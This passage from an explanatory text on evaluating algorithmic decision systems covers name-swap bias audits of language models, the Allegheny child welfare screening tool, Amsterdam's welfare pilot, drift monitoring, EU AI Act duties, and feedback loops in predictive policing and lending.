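However, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name and pronouns. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore tested the wording separately from the names and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a male name and pronouns clearly did so in only four. An auditor who changed everything together would have attributed the effect to the name, when it came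 partly from the wording.

The wording of a job advert can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive language lowered the scores that six freely downloadable models gave to women. The prompts stated each candidate's demographic group, and this label was the main cause of the gaps in scores, so the result may not hold when a prompt gives only a name.

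How a model is asked to judge people can reverse the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants.

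Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models nearly always split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the stories also differed, which disguised the test, the gap grew to $121. The models may have split the money more evenly in the obvious test because they detected it, but as Lukk acknowledges, an equal split is also the correct answer to identical appeals.

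In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference.

Failing to find a disparity is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in some rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48. They estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so they could not distinguish it from no gap. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian claimants, but only in hiring.

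Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic effect, or larger. In a side test, Black applicants at first seemed to do 0.32 points worse under a reworded prompt. But the Black and White names had appeared on different applications, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers compared the same ones. They recommend that auditors ask the question in several formats, plant a known disparity, and check that every group has the same applications.

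The newest of these results suggest that names don't have large effects in hiring. But small gaps can still add up if one model screens millions of people. Vohra and Ravikiran also warn that a model that passes a test in one format may fail it in another.

### After a clean result

A name is a weak signal of who someone is. A model that ignores names may still react to dialect, a photograph or club membership. It may also treat people fairly as applicants but not in another role. When Alexander and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play people with different political views, only 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while all the characters with other views did.

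A model can also treat groups differently even when their overall results are equal. Ferrara points out that it can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. Individual members of the group may still lose out. To detect this, an auditor has to examine how each feature affects the decisions, as well as the overall rates.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that a model's scores show who ranked highly, but not who got a job offer. Managers might overrule the software more often for one group, or an earlier advert might have discouraged some people from applying.

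Comparing groups can't reveal a harm that falls on all of them equally. A hotline score could have the same error rates for Black and White families and still send investigators to the wrong homes in both groups. To detect this, the county would have to compare outcomes for families with and without the score.

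## Measuring effects once the system is in use

Allegheny County gave its hotline score to all screeners at once, so the county's evaluators could not compare families with and without a score over the same months. They had to estimate what would have happened without the tool, which evaluators call the counterfactual. The main impact evaluation designs differ in how they estimate the counterfactual.

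### Separating the tool from everything else

Suppose a county starts using a score, and the accuracy of its investigations (the share that find a child who needs help) rises from 70% to 76%. A before-and-after comparison counts all 6 points as the score's effect, even though the county may have hired better staff that year or callers may have started to report more serious cases.

An evaluator with monthly figures can use an interrupted time series, which means fitting a line to the months before the tool's launch, extending it, and measuring how far the later months depart from it. This accounts for a steady trend, but it can't separate the tool's effect from that of a new policy that began in the same month.

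A comparison group helps with changes that affect other places too. Suppose accuracy also rose in a similar county that had no tool:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the tool | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Similar county without it | 68% | 72% | +4 points |
| **Estimated effect of the tool** | | | **+2 points** |

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the tool, accuracy in the first county would also have risen by 4 points. The counties can start at different levels, but they have to be on parallel trends. If the first county would have improved by 5 points anyway, the tool added only 1, and if it would have improved by 7, the tool reduced accuracy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, so evaluators usually check whether accuracy in the two counties moved together in earlier years. This makes the assumption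 more believable but doesn't prove it.

The estimate also combines the sampling error of four percentages. If each percentage came from 2,000 investigations, an approximate 95% interval for the effect would run from −2 to +6 points, so the tool might have had no effect.

In a randomised trial, staff see scores for a randomly chosen set of reports. Apart from the score, the reports with and without one differ only by chance, so the evaluator no longer has to assume parallel trends. But the county has to withhold the score for some families. Staff may also learn from the scores they see and judge the other reports differently, which would make the measured effect too small.

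Every study design measures the tool against whatever it replaced. Allegheny County (2024) notes in a review of the evidence that most child welfare agencies already use another risk assessment. About two thirds of US states have a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk tool that staff complete by hand. Allegheny's screeners had relied on their own judgement, so the same model might help less in a county that already has a good checklist.

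### The 2019 evaluation in Allegheny

The county began arranging evaluations in 2015, the year before the launch. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children in reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 in reports from December 2016 to May 2018. All of these reports were of the type that screeners may turn away.

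The researchers left out the first four months after the launch because including them could have biased the results. During that time, the county showed no score if none of the children in a report was in its records, even if it knew a lot about the parents. This often happened with newborns.

Nobody knows which children were in danger, so Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had to judge accuracy by what happened after each decision. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as providing services, or received another report within 60 days. They counted a decision to turn a report away as accurate if no new report came in that time.

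| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate investigations, White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate decisions to turn a report away | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Share of reported children investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that screeners correctly chose about 24 more children a month for investigation after the tool was introduced, nearly all of them White. Accuracy fell slightly for reports that screeners turned away, but this could be due to chance. Investigations were less common after the launch than before it, but they had already been declining, and the decline largely stopped once the tool was in use.

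The estimated improvement depends on the method. The plain averages differ by 3.8 points, or 2.9 after adjusting for the characteristics of the children and households. The interrupted time series gives an immediate jump of 10.2 points, after which accuracy fell by about half a point a month. These figures are compatible because the jump describes the moment of launch and the averages cover the next year and a half. A county that quoted only the jump would exaggerate the lasting benefit.

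None of the three figures isolates the tool's effect, because the county changed other rules at the same time. Screeners had needed a home visit before they could turn away a report about a family with a child under 7, and the county lowered that age to 4. It added visits for children who were home-schooled and for families with four or more uninvestigated reports in two years. Screeners also took on a bigger role in recommending decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore attribute the results to the tool "and associated policies".

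Their measure of accuracy also relies on the agency's own decisions. If investigators open cases unnecessarily, accuracy appears to rise. The investigators don't see the score, so it can't sway them directly, but they can have biases of their own. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that without knowing the true rates of neglect in each group, the gap in the figures could shrink even while the county was protecting children less equally.

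NCCPR (2019), an American group that campaigns against needlessly removing children from their families, accepted that the racial disparity in opening cases had narrowed, but objected to how this had happened. Such a disparity can narrow because the authorities intervene in fewer Black families or in more White ones, and people who think they intervene too often will welcome only the first. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported a wider concern that the evaluation had given such tools legitimacy and encouraged their spread.

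The evaluation compared children by race and age, so it could not reveal harm to other groups. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) describes an analysis the group did for the ACLU after the US Justice Department became concerned about the tool's treatment of parents with disabilities. Using county mental health services could raise a family's score, and the group concluded that the tool could discriminate against these parents. That finding is about the score's design, and learning what happened to these families would require comparing their investigations and removals before and after the launch.

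### Later findings on race and on the use of scores

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, studied a later version of the tool and used reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a comparison group. For neglect reports that led to an investigation, the risk of a child's removal within 180 days fell by 2.7 points from its level before the county used any tool. For abuse reports it fell by 1.5 points, so the tool might account for the 1.2-point difference. However, the later period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers warn that they couldn't fully separate the pandemic's effects from those of the tool.

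Rittenhouse and colleagues kept the pandemic out of their data by using only reports made up to September 2019. Before the tool launched, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Most of the change came from the highest-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default. The gap among those reports fell by 6 points, or about two thirds, and the reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, though not to its original size.

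This comparison assumes that trends for Black and White families would have been parallel without the tool. If the county made another effort to reduce disparities in 2016, its effect would be wrongly attributed to the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of no other change in screening connected to the launch, which is hard to reconcile with the new rules listed in the 2019 evaluation. Those rules would distort their estimate only if they affected Black and White families differently, which is possible.

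For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use abuse reports as a comparison group. They estimated that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. The 95% interval runs from a 3.5-point reduction to no reduction, so this evidence is weaker than the screening result.

They also looked for signs that the smaller gap had left children in danger. The share of reports that screeners turned away but that ended in a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. These results are encouraging, but they again depend on what the agency chose to confirm or do.

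Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022), studying the same county, found instead that the tool had not changed racial or socioeconomic disparities, and that screeners' decisions produced much smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have. The estimated effect therefore probably depends on the method and period chosen. Both papers give reasons to doubt that the tool worsened racial disparities in Allegheny.

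Two trials elsewhere offer stronger evidence about scores of this kind. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide together which reports to investigate. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose team had access to the score, though the teams investigated no more families overall. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the reductions in disparities in harm were not statistically significant.

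Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and fewer children had another report of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The fall in new reports may partly reflect the extra foster placements, since a child who has left home is less exposed to the people there. We can't tell from a count of reports whether those placements were good for the children.

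A score can only change outcomes if people act on it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. This fits the pattern in Allegheny, where the biggest changes came in cases with a default decision. An evaluator who finds no effect should therefore check whether staff used the tool before concluding that its predictions are worthless.

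### Health costs in place of health needs

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on the child protection agency's decisions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues also used an independent measure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), and exposed one of the best-known failures of a deployed algorithm. They studied commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. They obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

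The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that expensive patients are usually the sickest. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the scores with patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

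This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, and unequal access to care was one likely cause. The software learned from this lower spending and treated it as lower need. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated giving places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

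The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%. The study doesn't measure how much healthier the overlooked patients would have been with extra care, but it shows why evaluators need to measure an outcome other than the one the system predicts.

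### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested a model for bias and corrected it, but new problems appeared when it went live. The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to judge which welfare applications might contain mistakes and should be investigated. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, obtained the code, had the city run tests on its confidential data, and described the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

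The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

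Another measure gave the opposite impression. The model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.3% of the other applicants it flagged. The city preferred its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the developers gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants whose cases had deserved an investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. When they repeated the test, the gap between the two groups had nearly disappeared.

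From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city carried out more investigations, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

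Some of this was predictable, because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's cut-off was therefore too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may have come from a change in the applicants, a change in how investigators judged them, or chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

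According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city planned to decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. But the model replaced the old process for every application, so the city had no current results from that process for comparison. It could have measured the difference directly by sending a random half of the applications through the old process. The pilot was still useful because the city learned of the problems after three months and stopped.

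### Monitoring for drift

A system that passes its evaluation can get worse later because of drift, a change in the cases or in the world that makes a model's predictions less reliable. Sometimes the inputs change. Schools made about 13% of the neglect reports in the data of Rittenhouse and colleagues, so closing schools, as happened in the pandemic, would change the mix of cases. Other times the inputs look the same but mean something different. For example, if a county expands its mental health services, a record of using them may no longer indicate a crisis.

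An organisation can check immediately whether inputs have changed by comparing this month's inputs with the training data. Checking whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed takes longer, because the organisation has to wait for the outcomes. Allegheny County's child welfare model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, so the county can't fully test today's scores until two years from now. In the meantime, monitors need earlier signs, such as new reports within 60 days.

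Monitoring therefore depends on what the organisation records from the first day:

| What to log | What it can help to detect |
|---|---|
| Inputs, score and version of the model | Broken data links and changes in the mix of cases |
| What the staff member saw and decided, with reasons for departing from the score | Staff who ignore the tool or follow it blindly |
| Later outcomes, including for people the system did not flag | Missed cases and falling accuracy |
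| Group membership, where the law allows | Gaps between groups |
| Complaints and corrected errors | Harms that have no other measure |

The model version matters because a score's meaning can change between versions. Allegheny County replaced its model in November 2018 and updated it two months later because the available data had changed. To compare scores over time, Rittenhouse and colleagues used scores that a single later version had calculated for old reports. Data on later outcomes is the hardest to collect because an agency often doesn't learn what happened to people it didn't investigate.

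### Alarms that don't go off by chance

Someone also has to decide how bad a result must be to raise an alarm. Suppose a county tests every month whether its error rate has risen, and uses the usual 5% level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If the county tests five groups separately each month, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 95%. Staff who receive this many false alarms will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

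One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each would have to meet a level of about 0.4%, which keeps the total risk below 5%. But the county would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and it would miss more real problems because each month's data would have to be strong evidence by itself.

A sequential test accumulates evidence from month to month. Suppose the tool normally makes errors in 10% of cases, and the county wants to know if the rate rises to 15%. The county keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each error, it multiplies the number by 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, and after each correct result by 0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.944. It raises the alarm if the number reaches 20. If the error rate stays at 10%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the county checks.

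If 100 cases are checked each month and 15 of them are errors, the number would reach about 3.4 after one month, 11.6 after two and 39 after three, so the alarm would sound in the third month. Testing each month separately could miss the problem, because even at the normal error rate, 15 or more errors in 100 cases happen about 7% of the time.

This simple version reacts slowly to drift that starts late. In a normal month with 10 errors, the number falls to about a third of its previous value. After a year of such months, it would take 14 months at 15 errors a month to set off the alarm. Factories have long used a variant, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, in which the number never falls below 1, so the alarm comes after about three bad months, whenever they begin. But the county would lose the lifetime guarantee, because a chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm.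 The county would instead have to choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare, for example one every ten years on average.

The county also has to choose how large an increase is worth detecting. A product team has reason to prefer a high threshold because it has to deal with the alarms. It makes sense for someone outside the team to set the threshold before launch, with advice from people the system affects, and to name the person who must act when an alarm goes off. Otherwise the organisation can explain away each alarm.

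### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but only if people know that something has happened to them. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, when the agency decided not to investigate a report, the family often never learned of it. A child whom the agency wrongly leaves in danger is unlikely to complain. People with lawyers, time and fluent English are probably more likely to complain than others, so a low number of complaints from one group is poor evidence that the system treats that group well.

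Public databases collect reports of incidents involving many AI systems. The AI Incident Database lists alleged discriminatory effects of the Allegheny tool as Incident 502, with the ACLU's audit among its sources. Such databases omit unreported harms and don't record how many decisions each system made, so they can't show how often a system causes harm. They also capture sudden failures better than slow ones. For example, the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found couldn't be tied to one date or one victim, and patients who weren't selected by the software had no way to see that others with the same illnesses had been.

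The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the developer, must have a plan for monitoring the system after sale and must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it too, tell the provider about risks, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation using a model like Allegheny's could meet that minimum and still delete the logs long before it knew whether the predictions were right.

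Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that never compares outcomes between groups may never notice a discriminatory pattern, so reporting depends heavily on how well providers monitor their systems.

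For uses such as hiring, welfare and law enforcement, these duties apply in practice from 2 December 2027, the same postponed date as the fundamental rights assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

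## Feedback loops between a system and its data

Monitoring compares a system's predictions with later records. This comparison can mislead if the system helped to create those records, as when a high hotline score leads to an investigation and then a removal. Developers may also train the next version of the model on such records.

A test on data from before launch can't detect this feedback loop because the system had no influence on those records. A single test after launch can miss it too, because a score that leads to extra removals looks just as accurate as one that correctly predicts them.

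### Patrols drawn from an urn

Some US police forces have decided where to send patrols using software such as PredPol, which forecasts crime from past incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to explain how this practice can distort crime records.

In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one coloured ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

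Suppose the districts have the same crime rate, and a patrol finds a crime on half of its visits. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Crime found | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 67% | A | Yes | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 75% | B | No | 3, 1 |
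| 5 | 75% | A | Yes | 4, 1 |

On day 6, the officer has an 80% chance of going to A, although A has no more crime than B and is ahead only by chance.

The split eventually settles, but chance determines where. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the long-run share of red follows a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the share has a 95% chance of ending up between about 29% and 71%. Old imbalances also persist. An officer who chose districts by tossing a coin would eventually learn that A and B have equal crime rates, but if past patrols left 30 balls for A and 10 for B in the urn, A's long-run share averages 75%.

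If the crime rates differ even slightly, the model predicts that nearly all patrols will end up in one district. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and let *x* be B's share of the balls. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

0.11*x* ÷ [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)]

This is larger than *x* whenever both colours are in the urn. When *x* is 50%, for example, it is 52.4%. New balls therefore keep pushing B's share up, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B only 52.4% of them.

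The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens, and with such similar rates it would take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 balls, the average growth rates imply that B reaches a 60% share only after about 14,000 more incidents. The loop is faster if crime rates differ more. It is also faster if the software ignores old records, because new incidents then make up more of the data.

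Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the district with the most recorded incidents. That district would have received 56.7% of the patrols if they had been divided according to estimated drug use in the two districts.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrols' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the same Oakland district 59.9% of patrols, much closer to 56.7%. But this result assumes that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts with less reporting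 got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

To break the loop, Ensign and colleagues discard more of the incidents from heavily patrolled districts. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the incident to the urn only if the two balls have different colours. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the averages would be:

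| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of incidents kept | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents added to the urn | 9 | 9 |

The added incidents now reflect the equal crime rates. If B's rate were 11%, B would add 9.9 incidents to A's 9, which matches the ratio of their crime rates. A police force could also keep every incident and divide each district's count by its share of patrols. This is a standard method in surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

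The police can apply the correction to PredPol's input without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues repeated their year-long simulations 300 times. PredPol's uncorrected allocations varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

The correction assumes that officers detect the same share of crime in every district. If officers in A search people more readily and so discover twice as many offences from the same amount of crime, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime there. The model also leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if recorded incidents don't track true crime rates.

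Their target, patrols in proportion to crime, is a further choice. Residents who experience patrols as harassment might prefer a different one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Police can learn about unpatrolled streets from residents, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone observes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives examples from bail, where courts see rearrests only among people they release, and child welfare, where some outcomes, such as foster placement, appear only for families the agency investigates.

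D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlending company whose loan officers decided on applications. The company could check the cases where a model was stricter than the officers, because it knew whether those borrowers had repaid. It had no repayment records for people whom the officers had refused but the model would have accepted.

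Suppose a model would approve 500 applicants. Loan officers approved 400 of them, of whom 40 defaulted, and refused the other 100. The model's default rate would be 40 ÷ 500 = 8% if all 100 had repaid, and 140 ÷ 500 = 28% if all had defaulted. An auditor who tested the model only on the 400 known cases would report 10% and hide this uncertainty.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used real records from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so models could be tested on people the lender would normally have refused. Tests on accepted customers alone gave misleading results. Guessing the missing outcomes of refused applicants to improve a model's training had only modest potential. Correcting the evaluation was more promising, and the results suggested that using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by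 about 8%.

Retraining a model only on accepted cases can make an error worse. In an example adapted from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), 90% of loan applicants are rural, 10% are urban and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases urban applicants' scores and lowers rural ones. If the number starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only urban applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number as high as it can go, and the model predicts an even higher risk of default for rural applicants. The lender never finds out that they would repay, because it never lends to them. Training on outcomes for all applicants would have set the number to zero, which scores both groups equally.

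Few lenders would use such a rigid model, but the example shows that collecting more data of the same kind can't always correct a mistake. A lender may not be able to learn from its competitors either, since they may use the same model.

A randomised trial can fill part of the gap. Suppose loan officers decide 1,000 applications alone and another 1,000 with a model's advice:

| | Officers alone | Officers with advice |
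|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 380 |

Applications were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups contain about the same number of people who would default. The officers with advice approved ten fewer of these people, so they must have refused about ten more. By the same reasoning, they refused about 30 fewer people who would have repaid. D'Amour explains that a trial like this can measure the difference between the two ways of deciding, even when some outcomes are missing. For a model that makes decisions alone, such a trial can only narrow the range of possible error rates.

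### When predictions change what happens

A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative". In one example from the paper, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank first predicts 10% and observes 15%. It retrains its model to predict 15% and observes 17.5%, then predicts 17.5% and observes 18.75%. The rate approaches 20%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. An auditor at that point would find that the model's predictions matched the observed rate, although half of the defaults would not have occurred if the bank had predicted no defaults.

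Perdomo and colleagues describe this process in general terms. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ the loss, a measure of its error on a case Z. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on data that the previous version influenced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model again. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and

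ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a higher value means that the data determine the best model more firmly. β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. Retraining settles down if changes in the model shift the data weakly enough.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the bank measures squared error, β and γ are both 2. Since ε is 0.5, the gap between the bank's prediction and 20% halves with each retraining, from 10 percentage points to 5, then 2.5 and 1.25.

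If the condition fails, the model may never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers crowd onto it. The app then learns to predict congestion, drivers avoid the road, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates in the same way.

A stable model can still do harm, and it isn't always the most accurate one. At the bank's stable prediction of 20%, the average squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicted no defaults, the error would be 0.10, because half as many people would default. The convergence result assumes that the bank observes everyone's outcome, and auditors rarely know ε. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one makes convergence possible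 for a broader class of problems.

### How auditors can look for a loop

Developers can simulate repeated use of a system before launch. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols using crime records from Baltimore. In eight scenarios, they compared PredPol with two simpler hotspot maps, one based on a month of records and the other on a longer history. PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven scenarios, but on the last day the long-history map did best in six. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in all eight scenarios and under the long-history map in three, a difference that a test on the first day would have missed.

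The direction of PredPol's bias also depended on the data. With records of all crimes, it shifted police towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, but with records of aggravated assaults alone, it focused more on Black neighbourhoods. This is a reason to simulate a system with the data it will use.

A simulation costs less than a failed launch and puts nobody at new risk, but its results depend on its assumptions. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, assumed that residents everywhere reported 40% of them, and ignored any effect of patrols on crime. If the records already reflect biased policing, reassuring results from a simulation could make that bias seem legitimate.

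Semsar and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which human analysts chose the hotspots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The trial's researchers found no significant racial differences in arrests. They did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over long use, so the trial can't establish whether a runaway loop occurs in practice.

Once a system is in use, making a small share of decisions at random can reveal outcomes that would otherwise be missing from its data. Suppose a lender approves 200 randomly chosen applicants from those its model would refuse, and 60 default. The lender can then estimate the default rate among all applicants the model would refuse at 30%, give or take about 6 points. If each loan is $1,000, the defaults could cost the lender up to $60,000, and the borrowers who default may be worse off than if they had been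 refused.

A child protection agency could not defend ignoring a child in apparent danger to get better data, and visiting low-risk families at random would subject them to needless investigations. The agency could randomise only borderline cases, but it would then learn little about families far from the cut-off. It could also randomise whether staff see the score, as Grimon and Mills did.

Differences between staff can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may approve a case that another would refuse. The method places no extra burden on applicants, but it works only if cases reach staff more or less at random, and it can't reveal the outcomes of people whom every staff member would refuse.

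*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing directly whether predictions change outcomes, by assigning predictions at random and comparing the results. If 100 of 500 borrowers randomly labelled "high risk" default, compared with 70 of 500 labelled "low risk", a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the labels probably affected the default rate. Comparing the model's own high and low predictions wouldn't show this, because those borrowers already differ. But the test requires acting on predictions known to be arbitrary, which is hard to justify if they affect someone's freedom or safety.

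A gentler method adds a little random noise to each live prediction and checks whether the noise affects the next prediction for the same item. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) argues that it can do so only through a feedback loop. The method can therefore find loops that run through routes nobody suspected, which is useful in large systems where models feed into each other.

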